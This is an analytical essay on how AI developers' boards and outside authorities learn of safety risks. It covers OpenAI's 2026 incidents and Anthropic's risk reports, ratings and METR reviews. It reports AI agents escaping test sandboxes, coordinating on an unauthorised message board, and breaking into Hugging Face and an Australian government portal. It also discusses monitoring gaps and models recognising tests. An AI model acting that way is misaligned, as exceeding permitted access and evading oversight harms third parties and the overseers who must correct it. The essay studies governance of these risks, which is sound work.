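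The duty of oversight applies to these companies as it does to Boeing. A court could easily regard preventing serious failures as mission critical for a developer whose stated purpose is to make AI safe or beneficial. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite *Caremark* and *Marchand* to argue that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that employees use without approval, even if they do not. They also rely on Australian and British law, and their argument goes too far for Delaware, where directors are liable for poor oversight only if they knew they were failing in their duty.

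None of the Delaware rulings requires a board to receive a probability. The courts looked for committees, regular discussion, reporting rules and bad news alongside good, and Zurn stressed that directors have wide discretion over how to design a system. A board would probably meet the duty without hearing a number if it met the safety staff every quarter and heard that the risk from a new model was "very low", along with the reasons and the main disagreements. The duty also does not require the staff to produce a number.

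An officer's position changes once an alarming estimate exists. If a head of safety receives a well-supported internal estimate of a 5% chance that a model will cause a serious failure within a year, and knowingly tells the directors that the risk is very low, that looks like a bad-faith failure to report a red flag. The officer could comply by passing on the 5% figure, or perhaps by saying plainly that staff see a substantial chance of disaster. But if one researcher out of 40 says 5% and the others say less than 0.1%, the officer could defend leaving out the outlier as a matter of judgement, although many directors would want to know about it. So the law appears to require a working reporting system and to forbid officers from concealing serious warnings in bad faith. It doesn't require directors or officers to use numerical estimates, and because it concerns what reaches the board, it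 creates no separate duty to tell a regulator.

No Delaware court appears to have applied these rules to an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. It is unclear whether the rules cover such a risk if the company is breaking no law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the business risk of subprime mortgages, whereas *Marchand* and the Boeing case both involved safety risks that regulators already policed. New AI safety laws make a developer's position more like Boeing's than Citigroup's. It is also unclear whether a forecast can be a red flag before anything has gone wrong. Blue Bell's managers had reports of contamination and Boeing's directors knew of a crash, while an AI developer might have only its staff's judgement about an event that has never happened.

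Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The case may show what a developer owes the public, but the court is unlikely to decide what the developer's officers must tell its board.

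## What OpenAI's board and outside authorities were told

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned to the job within days. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into several outside computer systems. The company published an unusually detailed account of which staff had noticed warning signs and when, but it has published much less about what its directors were told.

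### The 2023 dispute

The board gave no examples in its statement, and it could not keep Altman from returning. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Microsoft, a key investor, also intervened.

The most serious allegation about safety came later, from Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who, as a director, had voted to fire Altman. She said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell whether those processes worked. She did not name the processes. Other complaints had less to do with safety. Transformer recounts reports that Altman had led one director to believe, falsely, that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board.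 Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. In March 2024 the company announced that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and returned him to the board. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the old board had fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security.

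The lawyers' explanation of why the board acted does not really contradict Toner's description of what the board had heard. Directors who think a chief executive misdescribes his safety processes may stop trusting him without deciding that any product is dangerous. It is hard to know how closely the lawyers looked at what Altman had told the directors about safety, because OpenAI did not publish the full review and The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

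In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her broader complaint that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

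Murati's testimony makes Toner's account more believable, because Murati testified under oath and also described a safety process. But her testimony is about what Altman told another executive, and doesn't show that he misled the board. Murati and Musk each now run an AI company that competes with OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

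The former directors' testimony was more general. Toner said that OpenAI gave safety less priority after it added a for-profit business, Courthouse News reported. McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing that business, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour. Sutskever, who was also a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing.

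The directors' accusation that Altman lacked candour is well documented, as is a senior executive's distrust of him. The main evidence that he gave the board false information about safety is still Toner's account.

### Who receives safety findings now

OpenAI has since built a more formal reporting line. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what new models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to management. It also oversees OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Safety and Security Committee is above management and is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company. OpenAI describes the committee's role as independent oversight of safety and security practices.

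Under the 2025 version of the framework, the committee can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. But directors can only demand a report if they know there is something to ask about. Staff findings normally pass through the advisory group and then management before they reach the committee, so someone could still soften or omit an estimate along the way.

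In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is an AI safety researcher who advises the US government on technology, and he worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021. He also attends the operating company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. A day after joining, he wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid gains in AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

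A director with such views is less likely to accept a reassuring summary. But Christiano's views concern the whole industry, and like any other director, he depends on staff and executives to learn how risky a particular OpenAI model is. He also said that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### The record for 2026

The table shows how long information took to travel in five cases. Each period starts when someone at OpenAI is first known to have had the information, though someone may have had it earlier.

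| The information | Who at OpenAI had it | Who heard next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of new models in testing was too weak | Two employees, months before the July attack | Executives, by email | No dates published |
| Agents were using an unauthorised message board and the internet | An internal team, late May | The public, through a conference talk, 5 August | About ten weeks |
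| Agents had taken over an internal software server | Incident responders, 5 July | JFrog, the maker of the server software, 6 July | One day |
| Agents had broken into Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Investigators, 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July, and the public, 21 July | One day at most |
| An agent had breached the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June | The security team, by 12 August | The Australian agency responsible, 10 September | At least 29 days |

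The employees' warnings are the least certain item in this section. A New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, reported that two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no new security measures. The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange itself is fairly well established, but they did not name the executives or give dates. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article disclosed.

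OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them, according to DT Next, which carried the article in full. The executives answered the emails, so they evidently read them. They may have judged that the existing monitoring was good enough for tests in a closed environment. The emails, as the reporters describe them, pointed to a weakness without estimating how likely it was to cause harm, which made them easier to set aside than a numerical estimate would have been.

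### Signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report on the attack contains better evidence. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the same kind of message board in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

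On 5 July another alert led responders to a server that agents had taken over. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI reported the underlying software flaw to JFrog the next day. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. By then about 40 days had passed since the internal team's observation, and eight since the on-call staff had identified a message board themselves. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

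OpenAI does not name the team that noticed the activity in May or say whom it told. Perhaps nobody tried to report it, or perhaps somebody did and the recipient thought it was minor. Staff saw plenty of odd behaviour from models in training, and the May activity would have looked less alarming before the attack. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) put it more strongly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

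OpenAI's staff knew how to handle a software flaw and told the supplier, JFrog, about it within a day. They had no equally clear procedure for reporting that agents were cooperating against instructions. OpenAI has since promised one, with set triggers for escalation, a list of teams that must take part, and rules on who can halt a test or notify affected outsiders. Its published outline does not specify when the board must be told.

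### Who heard about the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after an alert the day before, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face at once. Most of the delay therefore came before OpenAI understood what had happened. The FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI realised its part in it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

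It is less clear what OpenAI then told the US government. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, a company spokesperson said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and had been transparent about its findings. The spokesperson did not say which authorities or what they had learned. In late July, around the time of a meeting with US lawmakers, Altman acknowledged that the agents might have hacked other systems too, according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. He was right, and it was useful that he disclosed this uncertainty while OpenAI was still investigating.

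OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published 91 pages of their own analysis. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had given the two organisations about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, but had asked them to examine only 7–13 July. Those dates cover most of the attack, which is a sensible focus for researchers studying the agents, but exclude the May observation and the June decision to let the test continue. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who in the company knew what before the attack.

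OpenAI's own report was also limited in scope. It describes other organisations whose systems the agents entered while attacking Hugging Face. When the report came out, OpenAI's security team had already recorded the unrelated breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not hear about that breach for another 15 days.

### How the news reached the Australian government

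Australia is the only place where outsiders can follow the information after it left OpenAI. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged into a timeline. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team searched billions of past agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

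On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September, 92 days after it happened and nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency.

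The description of the incident mattered as well as the date. In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. It also disclosed that the model had read internal files and created a test file on the server, and reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. Services Australia rated the impact "low", and officials advised the minister that the incident had no regulatory implications. Those judgements were reasonable for a minor data breach, but the low rating did not reflect the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system when nobody had asked it to.

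Prime Minister Anthony Albanese took a much graver view. He told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and made the breach public, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*. Officials had earlier worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A government that receives a disclosure can have its own reasons to delay making it public.

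OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised immediate notification and regular updates, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. This claim was untested because Anthropic had found no breach of an Australian government website.

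Australian law may not have required OpenAI to notify anyone sooner. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said OpenAI's notice was neither timely nor complete and went to the wrong place. But government sources thought the company had probably not broken Australian law, according to a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

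### What the board knew

The earliest public sign of the board's involvement dates from 27 July. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, quoted a spokesperson saying that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face attack. The committee therefore knew about the attack within a week of OpenAI discovering it. But the public had known since 21 July, so this does not show that directors knew before outsiders did.

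OpenAI's technical report states that response teams regularly briefed executive leadership and that the investigation went through the company's safety governance, including the committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published the date on which it first told the board. There is also no public record of whether directors heard about the employees' emails, the May observation or the 27 June decision, or whether they heard about the Medicare breach before September. Altman, the chief executive, is also a director and may have known about some of these. Employees told The New York Times that he was not closely involved in security, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions. Even if Altman knew, the board may not have discussed the matter. At TEPCO, two directors knew about the tsunami figure, but the board never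 discussed it.

The missing record is not evidence of concealment, since companies rarely publish board minutes and OpenAI wrote its report mainly to help other developers with security. But without that record, it is hard to say whether anyone failed in a duty. Under the Delaware rulings on officers, an executive could be liable for knowingly withholding a serious warning from the board in bad faith. The emails about monitoring might count as such a warning, although a general complaint is weaker than evidence that agents had already escaped. The people who had that evidence in May and June were apparently well below executive level. If they did not report it to their superiors, the legal question would be whether OpenAI had a working system for bringing such findings to its directors.

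### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council.

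They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. They asked the company to preserve humans' ability to monitor what advanced models are thinking, to keep its researchers talking openly with the rest of the safety field, and to honor its promise to give outside evaluators standing access. Altman had made that promise on 12 September, less than a month earlier.

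OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, which Financial Express printed in full, referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. The company denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

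The researchers gave separate accounts of what they had heard from the company:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking anything.
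- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email inbox. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence which side is right. They could both be partly right, since a company can find a breach of its rules and still punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive material, including details of security flaws that attackers could use. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and Wang, by her own account, reported her mistake herself. The findings of OpenAI's internal investigation and the rules in force at the time would help settle the matter, though the researchers say that staff were still writing some of those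 rules during the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers wrote in the letter that they had contacted outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said that directors had supported Balesni's work on monitoring. If so, some directors were hearing directly from safety staff and could check what executives told them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the board lost those contacts inside the company, and other employees may now hesitate to take their place, whether or not whistleblower law would protect them.

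## Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has a written procedure for informing its directors, while OpenAI has published little about what it tells its own. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that rates the severe risks from its models and explains the ratings, and to share each report with its board. Its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out who writes, approves and reads these reports. Anthropic published the first full report in February 2026 and the second in August, and METR has reviewed parts of both.

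### Who reads a report, and when

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues criticise it, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report, judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do with the models. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

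The feedback may be more useful to directors than the report, because it can show that a specialist thought a rating was too low. At TEPCO, the engineers' handout on the split among seismologists went to one executive. A similar paper at Anthropic should reach every director. But the report's authors may revise it in response to the feedback, and the policy doesn't require anyone to send the board earlier drafts, so directors might read a criticism without seeing the original passage.

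Executives normally decide first and then inform the board. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The stricter rule is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

Anthropic's directors receive a risk report automatically, while OpenAI's may have to ask management for one. But Anthropic's policy gives its directors no explicit vote on most of the decisions it covers.

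Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these complaints, and Anthropic must notify the board promptly if it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. An executive would find it hard to leave a well-known danger out of a report that so many informed employees can read, but those employees would not necessarily know what the executive told directors in person.

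The policy doesn't list regulators among the recipients, so under this policy alone a regulator sees the same public version as everyone else. Anthropic says it will address legal requirements in separate documents.

### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic may cut material from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or keep dangerous details from attackers, among other reasons. It promises to mark every cut and tries to explain each one briefly.

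The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the public can't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and it could publish a heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model without an outside review.

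The Trust can fill this gap. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The review can be private, so the public might never see the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when the report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at least request a review next time.

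When a review takes place under the policy, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Directors will often have read the report before any outsider has checked it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

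### How the misalignment rating changed

Anthropic tried out the risk report format before making it company policy. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that models deployed by that summer would act against their developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published their report with two reviews, one by colleagues and one by METR. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later that month it rated the same model in its first *Risk Report* (2026). In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models in use on 15 July.

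| Published | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026, first full report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
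| 14 August 2026, second full report | Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2 | Low |

When Anthropic introduced the full reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it published its ratings in words rather than numbers. With the April rating, Anthropic said that the risk had risen but used the same label. If "very low" meant anything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could rise fifty-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, without a change of label.

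Anthropic also changed its definition of the event behind the label. In February it included harm from innocent mistakes that a model might make in a high-stakes setting. In April it excluded honest mistakes but added "significantly harmful" outcomes to the catastrophic ones. The August report also leaves out honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz notes. One argument for this is that the safeguards against a careless model differ from those against a deceptive one. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm he saw in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and a report that concentrates on deliberate harm could miss something similar.

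Anthropic also corrected a reassurance in the April update. It warns there that it will need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, but now adds that it sees "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the alignment failures it found in Mythos Preview. That qualification appears to date from 10 April, three days after publication, when Anthropic revised the passage and explained in a changelog that it was discussing failures similar to those in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". Without the qualification, a director could have read the passage as optimism about models that Anthropic had not built yet. The changelog doesn't quote the old wording, so readers need an earlier copy to see how much Anthropic narrowed the claim.

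Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing three incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in these incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but changed the rating because it had become less certain.

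Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of that decision, according to a review by an instance of Mythos 5 that Anthropic printed in the report. Anthropic had given the model access to internal documents, code and Slack channels and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them, saying it would have done more with more time. A Claude model is a strange choice to review a report on Claude models, and the check took 24 minutes, but the model criticised the company that built it and had access to records that most outside reviewers never see.

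In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model the first full report had rated without taking the incident into account. Anthropic had originally searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

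### The biological-weapons ratings

In the February report, Anthropic rated three other risks. It called the risk from automated research very low. It called the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon very low but not negligible, and the same risk for novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

The rating for known weapons turned out to be based on incomplete information. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test Claude and rate its answers, because a software flag intended for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic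 conceded that many vendors' screening was inadequate.

Anthropic looked for misuse by running Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors and its staff had typed on the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 more came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although staff would not have seen a dangerous conversation that the model failed to flag.

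Anthropic now says the risk its models posed in February was low rather than very low, because the first report had overlooked the contractor platforms. It also thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had assumed. Nobody appears to have hidden the problem from the board. A rule against selective disclosure wouldn't have helped, since the people writing the report evidently didn't know about the gap.

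Anthropic closed the gap in April and described it publicly on 14 August. Under its policy, the company generally reports changes and lapses in its safeguards in the next risk report, so the delay was probably within the rules. But if staff understood the gap when they closed it, outsiders relied for about four months on a rating that staff had reason to doubt.

Between the two reports, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help" a capable group to one that can substitute for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic said its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but Mowshowitz worries that it covers only one of the ways a model could help.

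### The argument behind the misalignment rating

Anthropic gave a more formal argument for its misalignment rating in August than it gives for its other ratings. It counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if two conditions hold. A reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for Claude, and it could affect what the model does. Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim. It divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that are pervasive (appearing across a wide range of situations) and unknown kinds that depend on an unusual context. The risk is then a sum over the three kinds:

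Risk = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
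| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

In the middle row, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, so *p* × *u* is 0.02%. Another might take the same words to mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, or 125 times as much.

The size of the harm is just as unclear. In February and April, Anthropic said it was concerned with misalignment that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. An increase of half adds 0.5 percentage points for a reader who thinks the existing risk is 1%, and 10 points for one who thinks it is 20%. If the first reader also takes the lower figure and the second takes the higher one, the added chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million for the first and 1 in 400 for the second. Both readings are reasonable, and a director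 could not tell which is closer to what the staff believe.

Numbers would also make it easier to see how the claims depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A model that could hide its behaviour would be more likely both to have undetected misalignment and to get past the safeguards. If *p* and *u* were both three times higher than Anthropic thinks, that part of the risk would be nine times higher. Some of the evidence for the first claim comes from tests, and Anthropic concedes in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise.

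Mowshowitz accepts that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the current models. He disagrees that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain it, because misalignment that appears in many situations and still goes unnoticed has already evaded the monitoring. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice that its models had internet access during cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic could reply that covert sabotage would take much more skill and persistence than the break-ins during those tests did.

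He also found a problem with the addition. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so he argues that the overall rating could not have been "very low" in any case. Anthropic may have meant to leave engineered misalignment out of the sum, or may have used "low" loosely. Readers could have checked if Anthropic had given a probability for each part.

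### METR's reviews

METR's most detailed published criticism concerns the February report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI systems speed up research, especially AI research, faster than society can cope with. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

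Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether every respondent thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

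Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than "unlikely". When Anthropic contacted them, four settled on "unlikely" and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which METR called inaccurate. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. This may well be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could correct only answers that overstated it. A director who read only the report's claim about the participants would not have known that five had first answered differently. Anthropic did mention the five in a separate document about the model, and METR expected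 it to correct the report.

Anthropic tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR's more basic objection was that a model could be dangerous well before that point. If AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing this review, but it made no redactions. It could also have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions during its checks. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August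 report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

METR had much more access for the August section on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data, but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

In February Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its summary table but "low for the time being" in the main text. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the August rating as staying at "low", although this is higher than the rating in the February table. The company admitted it was less confident than before because its clearest tests could no longer register improvements. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

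METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

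## Anthropic's prospectus and the probabilities its staff state in public

Anthropic largely decides what goes into its risk reports, but securities law governs what it must tell people who buy its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft of a Form S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company files this form before it first sells shares to the public, and most of the form is the prospectus that investors read.

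Anthropic published the filing on 26 October and amended it twice. The first amendment, on 2 November, still gave no price or number of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). The second, on 10 November, gave both, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The final price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

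### How Anthropic worded the risk

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, while the filing of SpaceX, which went public in June, has 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length alone doesn't reveal much, because companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can think of.

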